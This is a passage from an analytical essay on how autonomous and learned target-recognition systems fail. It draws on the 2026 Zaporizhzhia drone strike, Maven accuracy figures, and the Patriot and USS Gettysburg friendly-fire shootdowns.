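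Reuters' evidence concerns crashes and collision avoidance, and none of it shows a V-BAT selecting a target, but it may still matter for combat aircraft. Shield AI expects its larger X-BAT, designed to fly alongside fighter jets, to use the same flight controls, according to a company presentation that Reuters reviewed. Williams (2026), in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*, reports that the US Navy is contributing $150 million to the X-BAT's development. Reuters does not attribute the V-BAT crashes to the flight controls, so there may be no fault for the X-BAT to inherit. To find out, the Navy would need the original mishap reports from Shield AI's own fleet, which Miller says the company altered.

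## How do learned target-recognition systems fail, and can they tell?

An engineer could find the Patriot's clock error by reading the code, because a programmer had written the faulty instruction. Software that learns to recognise targets from examples can malfunction even when its code is correct and its computer is sound, because the error can be in what it learned. For example, it may label ambulances as armoured vehicles whenever there is snow on the ground. That malfunction would stay latent until the software encountered an ambulance in snow.

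### Rules and examples

An engineer writing a rule to recognise tanks might specify a vehicle more than six metres long with tracks and a turret. A colleague can read the rule, object that some howitzers fit it too, and add a condition to exclude them.

Nobody can read a learned recogniser in the same way. People label thousands of images, and a training program runs them through a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Whenever the network's output differs from the label, the program changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds the network labels most of the images correctly, but it may have millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "turret".

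Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call learned systems opaque, unlike systems built from written rules, which are generally transparent. A network can be so large that a specialist who understands how it works still cannot check all its connections. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks, before reviewers have finished checking the previous version. In one of their examples, a recogniser flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. An autonomous weapon with the same recogniser would have no guard to catch the mistake. Wood and Rebera still believe that people with good judgement can use opaque systems responsibly. If nobody can recall a weapon, its users would have to exercise that judgement before launch.

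### How a recogniser learns the wrong thing

Data drift is a change in the world that makes the training examples out of date. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of surroundings that change as a war goes on. Crews weld cages onto their tanks, soldiers get new uniforms, shelling turns streets into rubble, and snow covers ground that was green in every training image.

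Their paper reports no experiments, but it describes a common practice that helps explain why drift goes unnoticed. Developers usually split their images at random into training and test sets. If all the images were taken in summer, the recogniser is tested only on summer images. A score of 98% may be accurate on the day of the test, but it doesn't measure how well the recogniser will work in January.

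Colijn and Podar also mention changes in legal definitions. If the rules on who counts as a combatant change, the correct label for the same image can change, so a better camera would not help.

A recogniser can also give right answers for a bad reason. If most photographs of enemy launchers show desert and most photographs of friendly ones show forest, the recogniser may learn to tell them apart by the colour of the ground. Test images from the same collection will not expose the mistake, but the recogniser could then identify a friendly launcher in the desert as an enemy one.

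Civilian researchers have shown how odd these cues can be. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which software classified an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. On a battlefield such a trick would be spoofing, but a misleading word can also end up on an object by chance. The article also describes an October 2020 demonstration by a military sensor company, in which nobody was trying to deceive the software. An executive boasted that the company's algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, while the video marked a pedestrian and a tree as identical targets.

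*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, describes a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The software first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was about 25%, but its own confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the software "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

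Simpson gave a rough figure in a talk, and the article does not say how many images the testers used. They also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so we can't tell which change caused the errors. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is too wide to dismiss. If a weapon fired whenever its confidence exceeded 80%, and every answer came with a confidence near 90%, it would fire every time, even though three out of four labels were wrong.

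More varied images would help, but armed forces have few pictures of an opponent's missiles from unusual angles. Developers increasingly add synthetic images generated from real ones, but these can only cover the angles and other changes that somebody has anticipated.

### Why a good average can mislead

Suppose a recogniser classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 200, or 2%, are ambulances. It labels every other vehicle correctly but mistakes half of the ambulances for armoured carriers. Its 100 errors give it an overall accuracy of 99%. A second recogniser that made 100 errors at random across all the vehicles would get the same score, so a buyer who saw only overall accuracy could not tell the two apart, even though the second would misclassify only about two ambulances.

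The average also depends on what is on the road. If all the errors fall on one class,

overall accuracy = 1 − (share of that class × its error rate)

After a missile strike, ambulances might make up 20% of the traffic. This change in the mix of vehicles would reduce the first recogniser's accuracy from 99% to 90%, a tenfold increase in its error rate, even though neither the software nor the look of any vehicle had changed.

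If the shape of an ambulance causes the system to mislabel it, a second image will probably produce the same wrong label, and so will another drone running the same model. This is a common-cause failure, like a coding error in two channels that run the same program.

### Can software detect its own errors?

A recogniser in the field has no list of right answers to check itself against, so engineers have to use indirect signs of error. The simplest is the confidence score. In a common design, the network produces a raw score z for each class it has learned, and a formula converts the raw scores into percentages:

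confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j

Suppose the only classes are tank, truck and car, and the system gives a tractor raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The formula turns these into 94% for tank, 5% for truck and 2% for car, after rounding. It divides 100% among the three classes, so the 94% means only that "tank" fits much better than "truck" or "car". Some designs also score whether any object is present, but they learn that score from the same training images.

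Engineers can calibrate the percentages against results on labelled images, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If halving the raw scores achieved this, the tractor's percentage for "tank" would drop to 74%. But a correction that suits summer images may be wrong for winter ones, and engineers cannot work out a new one until somebody has labelled winter images.

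A separate detector can flag unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far the network's internal values for a new image lie from those for the training images. It flags any image beyond a set distance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of these but also 5% of the familiar ones. It will correctly flag 80 unfamiliar objects, miss the other 20, and flag 495 familiar objects by mistake. If the weapon holds its fire at every flag, it will also ignore any real targets among those 495. In smoke and rubble, the detector might flag almost everything, and a crew under attack would be tempted to switch it off.

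The detector also has nothing to flag when a familiar object has a new meaning but looks the same, such as an enemy tank that friendly forces have captured.

Another approach is to train several models and trust a label only if they agree. This is a good check for random errors but a much less reliable one for errors the models share. Suppose five models each misread 10% of objects. If their errors were independent, all five would misread the same object only once in 100,000 times. If half of each model's errors instead came from faults in the shared training data, such as wrong labels or missing winter images, all five would be wrong together on about 5% of objects, or 5,000 times as often. Different starting weights make the models disagree about borderline cases, but the models are still likely to agree on a wrong conclusion if all the training images support it.

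Comparing different kinds of sensors is more promising, because they can fail for different physical reasons. Popular Science mentions an infrared sensor that might mistake the heat of several radiators for people. A video camera could show that the heat comes from radiators. But thick smoke can degrade both sensors, and if the same people labelled the data for both, they may have made the same mistakes in each set.

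A weapon can also compare its sensor data with an outside record. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hoped after the Minab strike that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review. Because different people compile them, a public map may show a school that is missing from a military database.

The Air Force test provides evidence about only one of these checks, the confidence score, which failed badly. The figures for the unfamiliarity detector and the five models are illustrative. Real figures would require trials in conditions absent from the training data, and would have to include false alarms as well as errors caught.

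Cheap weapons may be unable to run such checks. The autonomous version of Russia's Molniya strike drone carries only a camera and an onboard computer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), so it has no second type of sensor to compare with the camera. It also has no radio link, so if its software detected a problem, it could not alert an operator. It could at most break off the attack, if its makers had designed it to.

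### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a drone of this kind killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators had sent about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line and let the software choose the target there.

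A program therefore chose what to hit in a place that people had chosen. This meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody approved the specific target or could stop the attack. Both sides routinely use more limited "last-mile" guidance, in which an operator picks the target and software steers the drone for the final seconds.

Some parts of this account have stronger evidence than others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. Reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer, in the wreckage of each of two drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed the identification.

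Only Ukrainian officials have described what was on such a computer. They said the module was not encrypted, and that specialists found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the module came from that drone or from another in the attack.

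| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No operator was steering the drones | No control antennas and no radio signals | Fairly strong |
| The software could select targets | Ukrainian officials' description of the code | Plausible, but from one side in the war |
| The drone was aiming at propane tanks | The classes in the code and the choice of a petrol station | Inference |
| The recogniser caused the miss | No published evidence | Unknown |

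Hindustan Times writes that the evidence of what the drone had done came from its module, but the reported contents show what the drone could do and include no record of its last seconds. The Insider says the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, while Hindustan Times says it hit the wall of an apartment building. Neither explains why it exploded there.

Several things could explain the miss. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly and steered the drone straight at them with a building in the way. The building may have hidden the tanks, so that the drone lost its target. An outdated terrain image may have led the drone off course, or damage or a gust of wind may have caused the miss. The software may also have mistaken something on the wall for a tank, which is the only one of these explanations that would clearly be a recognition error. To decide between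 them, investigators would need the camera images from the final approach and the labels and confidence scores that the software produced.

Spoofing looks unlikely, though the published evidence can't rule it out. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that such drones use neither control channels nor satellite navigation, so electronic warfare cannot affect them. He added that they usually run YOLOv5, an object-detection neural network. A misleading object in front of the camera could still fool them.

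The operators had chosen a petrol station in a city, so better recognition would not have made the attack safe for civilians. But the miss shows how hard it is to investigate a weapon that leaves no record. Euromaidan Press reports that a separate circuit in the AI Molniya destroys the drone if someone opens its top cover. The Russian side probably learns little as well, because a drone with no radio link cannot send back images of its mistakes, and engineers cannot easily correct the training data without them.

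### How accurate are systems in use?

The best public accuracy figures for a fielded American system are from 2024 and cover Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software that the US military used in Iran. Military Times, citing Pentagon data from a Bloomberg report, puts correct identification at about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

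On those figures, Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. Military Times gives no human score for bad weather, when analysts would surely do worse too. It also doesn't break the errors down by type, which matters because a recogniser that overlooks 40% of tanks is bad at finding targets, while one that labels 40% of buses as tanks is dangerous to give a weapon.

More recent official statements sound more confident but are less specific. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced computer-vision models for Maven, says the programme has made progress on objectives that include improving the models to "meet or exceed human" performance. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives no score with that claim. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports large gains in targeting speed but no error rates. The models may well have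 improved a great deal since 2024, but these statements do not show how much.

Human analysts remain responsible for checking Maven's labels, so some of its errors never reach a weapon. An autonomous weapon would act on those errors, so the recogniser's raw accuracy is a better guide to how such a weapon would perform than Maven's record with its analysts.

Figures from Ukraine mostly don't measure how often these systems pick the wrong target. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is based on experience and covers missed targets, not wrong ones. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether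 the guidance became more accurate or crews used it more often.

In trials that month, the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. According to Hindustan Times, the ministry said a person still decides whether to use the technology. The trials tested tracking and steering, but a drone could pass without having to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

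### Could learned systems err less often than people?

People also misidentify targets. The analysts in the Maven comparison were wrong 16% of the time, and a tired crew under fire may do worse. A recogniser does not get tired, and once engineers have corrected an error, they can install the new version in every weapon, although they have to test it again.

The volume of images is another argument for using recognisers. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Suppose those images show 1,000 launchers, and analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images, which show 100 of the launchers. At 84% accuracy, they find 84. A recogniser that finds only 60% of launchers but looks at every image finds 600. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a paper that urges American agencies to use more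 computer vision, argues on similar grounds that the technology is mature and that slow adoption is the problem.

This is a good case for using recognisers to search, but a much weaker one for letting them attack. In a search, an analyst can discard a false detection before it does harm. A recogniser in a weapon may also be replacing a pilot who watches one vehicle through a camera for a minute, rather than an overloaded analyst with a day's worth of satellite images.

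To show that a recogniser errs less often than people doing the same job, testers would have to give both the same scenes and the same time to decide. The scenes should come from places, seasons and periods the training data did not cover. Testers should count wrong attacks and missed targets separately for each class of object, and include cases where the software declines to answer. They should also test a person working with the software, since that may be the real alternative to full autonomy.

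Such a test would have to be large for rare classes. If people misread 2% of ambulances and the recogniser misread 1%, testers using separate samples would need about 2,300 ambulances in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If ambulances are 2% of all vehicles, each sample would need about 116,000 randomly chosen vehicles to include that many. Testers can reduce these numbers by collecting ambulances deliberately and showing the same ones to people and the recogniser, but only for classes they have thought to include.

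## What happened when hidden failures met real combat?

There are few public records of how recognition systems built with machine learning behave in combat, so the best evidence on hidden failures comes from older air defences that follow written rules. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In the Red Sea in December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy fighters and destroyed one. In both cases, official investigators could question the operators.

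The same questions apply to each case: what was already wrong and for how long, who knew about it, what triggered the failure, how long the crew had to respond, and what evidence of the error was available to them. In every engagement a person gave an order that led to the launch, so the answers apply only partly to weapons with no human in the loop.

### Patriots among 41,000 friendly flights

When the American-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003, it deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed their performance. The batteries' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the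 areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage. The board called this a "substantial success".

In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, the board argued, even a very unlikely error was liable to happen sooner or later. Some simple arithmetic supports this. If q is the chance that a battery mistakes a given sortie for a missile, then on average

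share of missile alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 41,000q)

If the batteries mistook one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, they would raise about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about 81% of alarms would be real. If they mistook one in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, and only 18% of alarms would be real. The batteries actually fired at nine missiles and two aircraft, which matches the first calculation, but crews may have held their fire at other, uncounted false alarms.

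The board found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, in which nearly every alarm is real, but it was poorly suited to Iraq, where crews had much more reason to doubt an alarm.

The batteries also needed a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly, and the board noted that many training exercises had already exposed the problem. It was "puzzled" that the armed forces had never found the resolve to fix it. The weakness was therefore only partly latent. People who had studied the exercises knew of it, but a crew in the desert could not tell which aircraft it would affect.

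### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry.

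The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an IFF query. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the radar and carries no transponder. As the Tornado descended, its path fitted the computer's criteria for such a missile, and the battery got no reply to its IFF query. The crew's screen then showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence.

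The computer had followed its program correctly, but the program's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered the many kinds in service worldwide, and the board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make a battery less likely to overlook an unfamiliar missile, but more likely to classify an aircraft as one.

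The missing IFF reply had a separate cause. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British air-defence unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times and found them set correctly.

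The fault had therefore probably existed for a few hours at most. The gap in the warning system was older, because it was part of the installation's design. The aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could not use it without knowing that they had a fault, and the board found the written instructions misleading.

All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes might not have helped that night. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

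The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon selected its own targets. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

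The crew had about one minute to decide. The board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing, which would have been the best evidence of the error. But the crew believed a missile was diving at their radar, and they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but little about the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms.

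British and American officials stressed different causes. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and not been negligent. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British version is more convincing. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, as the board of inquiry accepted, but so might tighter criteria, a different approach route or a crew that waited a little longer.

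The transponder had malfunctioned, and the Patriot battery was misdeployed, since its settings and equipment did not suit airspace where most objects were friendly. Nobody suggested that Iraq had deceived the Patriot, which rules out spoofing.

### The F/A-18

The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to prevent a repeat of the first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what they changed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

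In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only when an operator tells it to, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could keep tracking and classifying targets, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted to check each target again before engaging it.

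Then a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under the pressure of the moment.

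The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and carries its own radar seeker for the final approach. The seeker had no ballistic missile to detect and instead detected a US Navy F/A-18, which the PAC-3 destroyed. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004).

This failure had two hidden parts. The radar could produce a false track under certain interference, though Hawley does not say how long it had been able to do so. The other part was at most a few weeks old and came from the new standby rule. Returning a launcher to "ready" had been routine preparation, but under the new rule the same order also removed the last barrier to firing.

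A person was involved throughout, but by Hawley's account nobody decided to shoot at that moment, and the director believed he still had a decision to make. The F/A-18 shooting is therefore closer than the Tornado shooting to one by a weapon with no human in the loop, because the computer chose the target and human approval was an unintended result of procedure.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it held that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and did not. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the signs that a track is false stand out far more once investigators know that it was. He also doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit. But even if the board was right about the evidence, the director had only the missile's flight time to notice it, understand that his order had caused a launch, and abort the missile.

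After this second loss, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, but if one had, the rule meant to prevent unintended engagements could have stopped a battery from engaging it.

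### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy air-defence system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

These accounts are too brief to show why the Patriot tracked the aircraft or what the pilot saw in the cockpit. They do show that someone outside a friendly system can mistake its error for an attack. The Patriot's operators could not have prevented the strike by doubting their own screen, because it was the pilot who misread the situation and fired. If the fighter and the battery had both been autonomous weapons, the exchange could have become a small version of the "flash war" in UNIDIR's list of causes.

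### What Hawley had warned about

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. He had worked on studies of the Patriot since the late 1970s, when he learned that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system for intercepting nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among all kinds of air traffic. Early studies found its rules too brittle for ambiguous situations, and the Army advised against using automatic mode when it introduced the system in 1984.

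In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley believes that the Army came home overconfident. That is strange, given that a battery at Dhahran had failed to engage a Scud at all. But that failure was traced to a clock error that could be fixed, whereas the near misses exposed no specific fault to fix.

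In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research into automation implied for air defence. He argued for caution about automatic mode but, by his account, had no effect. The Army then reduced the experience of Patriot crews and the training they received. Training was mostly rote drills, and soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

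That seems to contradict the British board of inquiry, which described the crew that fired on the Tornado as fully trained. Both judgements could be true if the crew had completed a course that did not teach them what they needed. They could carry out an engagement but had little practice in deciding whether the computer had classified the target correctly. An operator with that training can stop a launch but has little basis for deciding to.

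Major General Michael Vane, whose inquiry in 2004 led to Hawley's study of the shootdowns, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This problem concerns human attention as much as the Patriot itself. The crew that shot down the Tornado could do less in their minute than they could have on a familiar task, because they first had to work out what was happening.

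Hawley's account needs some caution because he is describing his own prediction coming true. He reports that a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. Hawley himself makes the more modest claim that specialists can predict what kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not when or how often. His main point has independent support, since both the British board and the Defense Science Board criticised how crews had learned to trust the software.

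After 2003, the Army accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added checks before firing and taught crews to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The cruiser *Gettysburg*

In December 2024, twenty-one years after Iraq, the US Navy had a similar accident with a different weapon and a much better-informed crew. The *Gettysburg*, which carries the Aegis system, was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen.

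The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The press accounts that quote it disagree on a few details. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier reached the Red Sea ten days before the accident and that the cruiser followed four days later, on 18 December. But four days before 18 December is 14 December, which was seven days before the night of the accident. That matches The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which puts the strike group's arrival seven days before the accident and the cruiser's three days before.

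Problems with the ship's equipment had begun weeks earlier. Several crew members told investigators of frequent IFF faults. The display sometimes showed stale information or omitted replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. At other times it failed to match replies to the tracks that ships in the group share over a network. Link 16, the radio data link that ships and aircraft use to exchange their positions, also performed badly, with regular outages.

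Intermittent faults like this are harder to guard against than a complete breakdown. If the IFF display went blank, everyone would know not to rely on it. When the fault is intermittent, some friendly aircraft are still labelled correctly, so operators may conclude that the equipment works and that an aircraft without a friendly label isn't friendly. A quick check while the equipment happened to be working would have given the same false reassurance.

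The ship and the carrier group also had little recent experience of working together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that they had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The *Gettysburg*'s crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that preceded the accident. Many in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

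### From a fault to a missile

On the evening of 21 December, soon after the Navy launched its strikes, Link 16 failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded earlier than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders diverted some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object. The aircraft were now returning on a different schedule than planned.

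Several ordinary things then happened together. The watch changed in the combat information centre. A helicopter was landing on the *Gettysburg*, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D, which provides airborne radar warning for the fleet, had a radar fault. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

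According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who took over did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working. Others on board had seen plenty of evidence in the previous weeks that they were not, but had not properly passed it up the chain of command. The returning F/A-18s appeared as unknown, and the crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles.

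The operators believed that the IFF worked, so they treated the missing reply as evidence of an enemy. If they had known that it was faulty, they could have inferred almost nothing about the aircraft from the missing reply. An enemy also seemed more plausible because real cruise missiles had come at the ships in a raid a few hours earlier.

The *Gettysburg* fired two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. Universal Time on 21 December, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The crew of the first F/A-18 watched one rise from the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and both survived. The crew of the second F/A-18 saw the explosion and then another missile. They accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser was tracking a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

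### Five minutes without an order

The first signs of the mistake reached the strike group's staff almost immediately. At 11.25 its legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the duty officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire. The War Zone also reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

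The delay is damning, but it did not cause either launch, since the ship had fired both missiles within the first minute or so. It mainly left other aircraft at risk, including the third F/A-18. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports a finding that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot. To do so, he would have had to learn of the mistake and get an order through in roughly a minute.

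Investigators concluded that crews across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident before it began. In their report, they cited "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly, but the public accounts do not list them all. Some can be inferred from the setting. The F/A-18s were approaching their own carrier after a mission the group had launched, and the staff could see at least one friendly symbol by the time of the first engagement report.

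On that basis, the report judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. It called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", in a passage also quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy had already relieved him in January 2025. But the investigators did not treat him as the only cause. They found that he had poor awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that people at several levels could have stopped the engagement.

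The test they used is demanding, because the total information on a ship includes what one sailor knows about a faulty display, what another heard on the radio and what a third can see on a different screen. None of this helps the captain until somebody puts it together and tells him. It is reasonable to hold a captain responsible for whether his crew does that, but this does not mean he had all the information and disregarded it.

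### How large was the equipment's part?

The Navy's official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means sailors speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article lists the IFF and radar faults among the reasons the aircraft appeared as unknown.

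The fuller accounts make that claim hard to accept, unless it refers only to the missiles and launchers. According to The War Zone, the investigation listed the deficient IFF and data links among the circumstances of the decision. The strongest evidence came from officials who briefed reporters when the Navy released the investigation. They said the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, though that covers more than the IFF fault.

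An IFF problem in the software of many ships is a common-cause failure. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and any with the same fault might have lost a friendly aircraft's identification under similar conditions. A shared fault also weakens the usual advice to check a doubtful label with a neighbouring ship, because that ship's software may have the same defect. Checking could still have worked on this occasion, because the staff saw friendly symbols.

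The software did not make the accident inevitable, since the Navy knows of only one ship that fired on its own fighters here, and the same crew left a third aircraft alone. But without the false "unknown" labels, the captain would have had much less to misjudge. By the tests for separating causes, the IFF fault was a malfunction, and the choice to fire was an active failure that depended on it. By attacking earlier than expected, the Houthis helped create the conditions in which the ship's faults mattered, though nobody has claimed that they deceived its sensors.

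### Who held the missing information

Side by side, the three shootdowns differ most in where the evidence of the error was.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was already wrong | Silent IFF fault, missing codes, broad missile criteria | False track possible; "ready" now meant "fire" | Intermittent IFF and data-link faults, little joint training |
| For how long | IFF fault probably hours, criteria longer | New meaning of "ready" a few weeks at most | Weeks |
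| Who knew | Not the aircrew; exercises had shown that Mode 4 was unreliable | Not the tactical director, or he forgot | Earlier watches, but not the one on duty |
| What brought it out | Descent towards the battery | Radar interference, then the order | Changed flight plan soon after a raid |
| Time to prevent or stop it | About a minute | Flight time of the missile | Enough, according to investigators |
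| Evidence within reach | Flight path about to change | Disputed | Several signs that the aircraft were friendly |

The isolated Patriot crew lacked a wider view of the airspace, and the British board reasonably thought that better communications would have helped. But the crew of the *Gettysburg* had at least parts of that wider view, and commanded the air defence of the whole group, and still fired. Better connections between units are useful, but they will not prevent this kind of accident if the people at the screens do not know which information to distrust.

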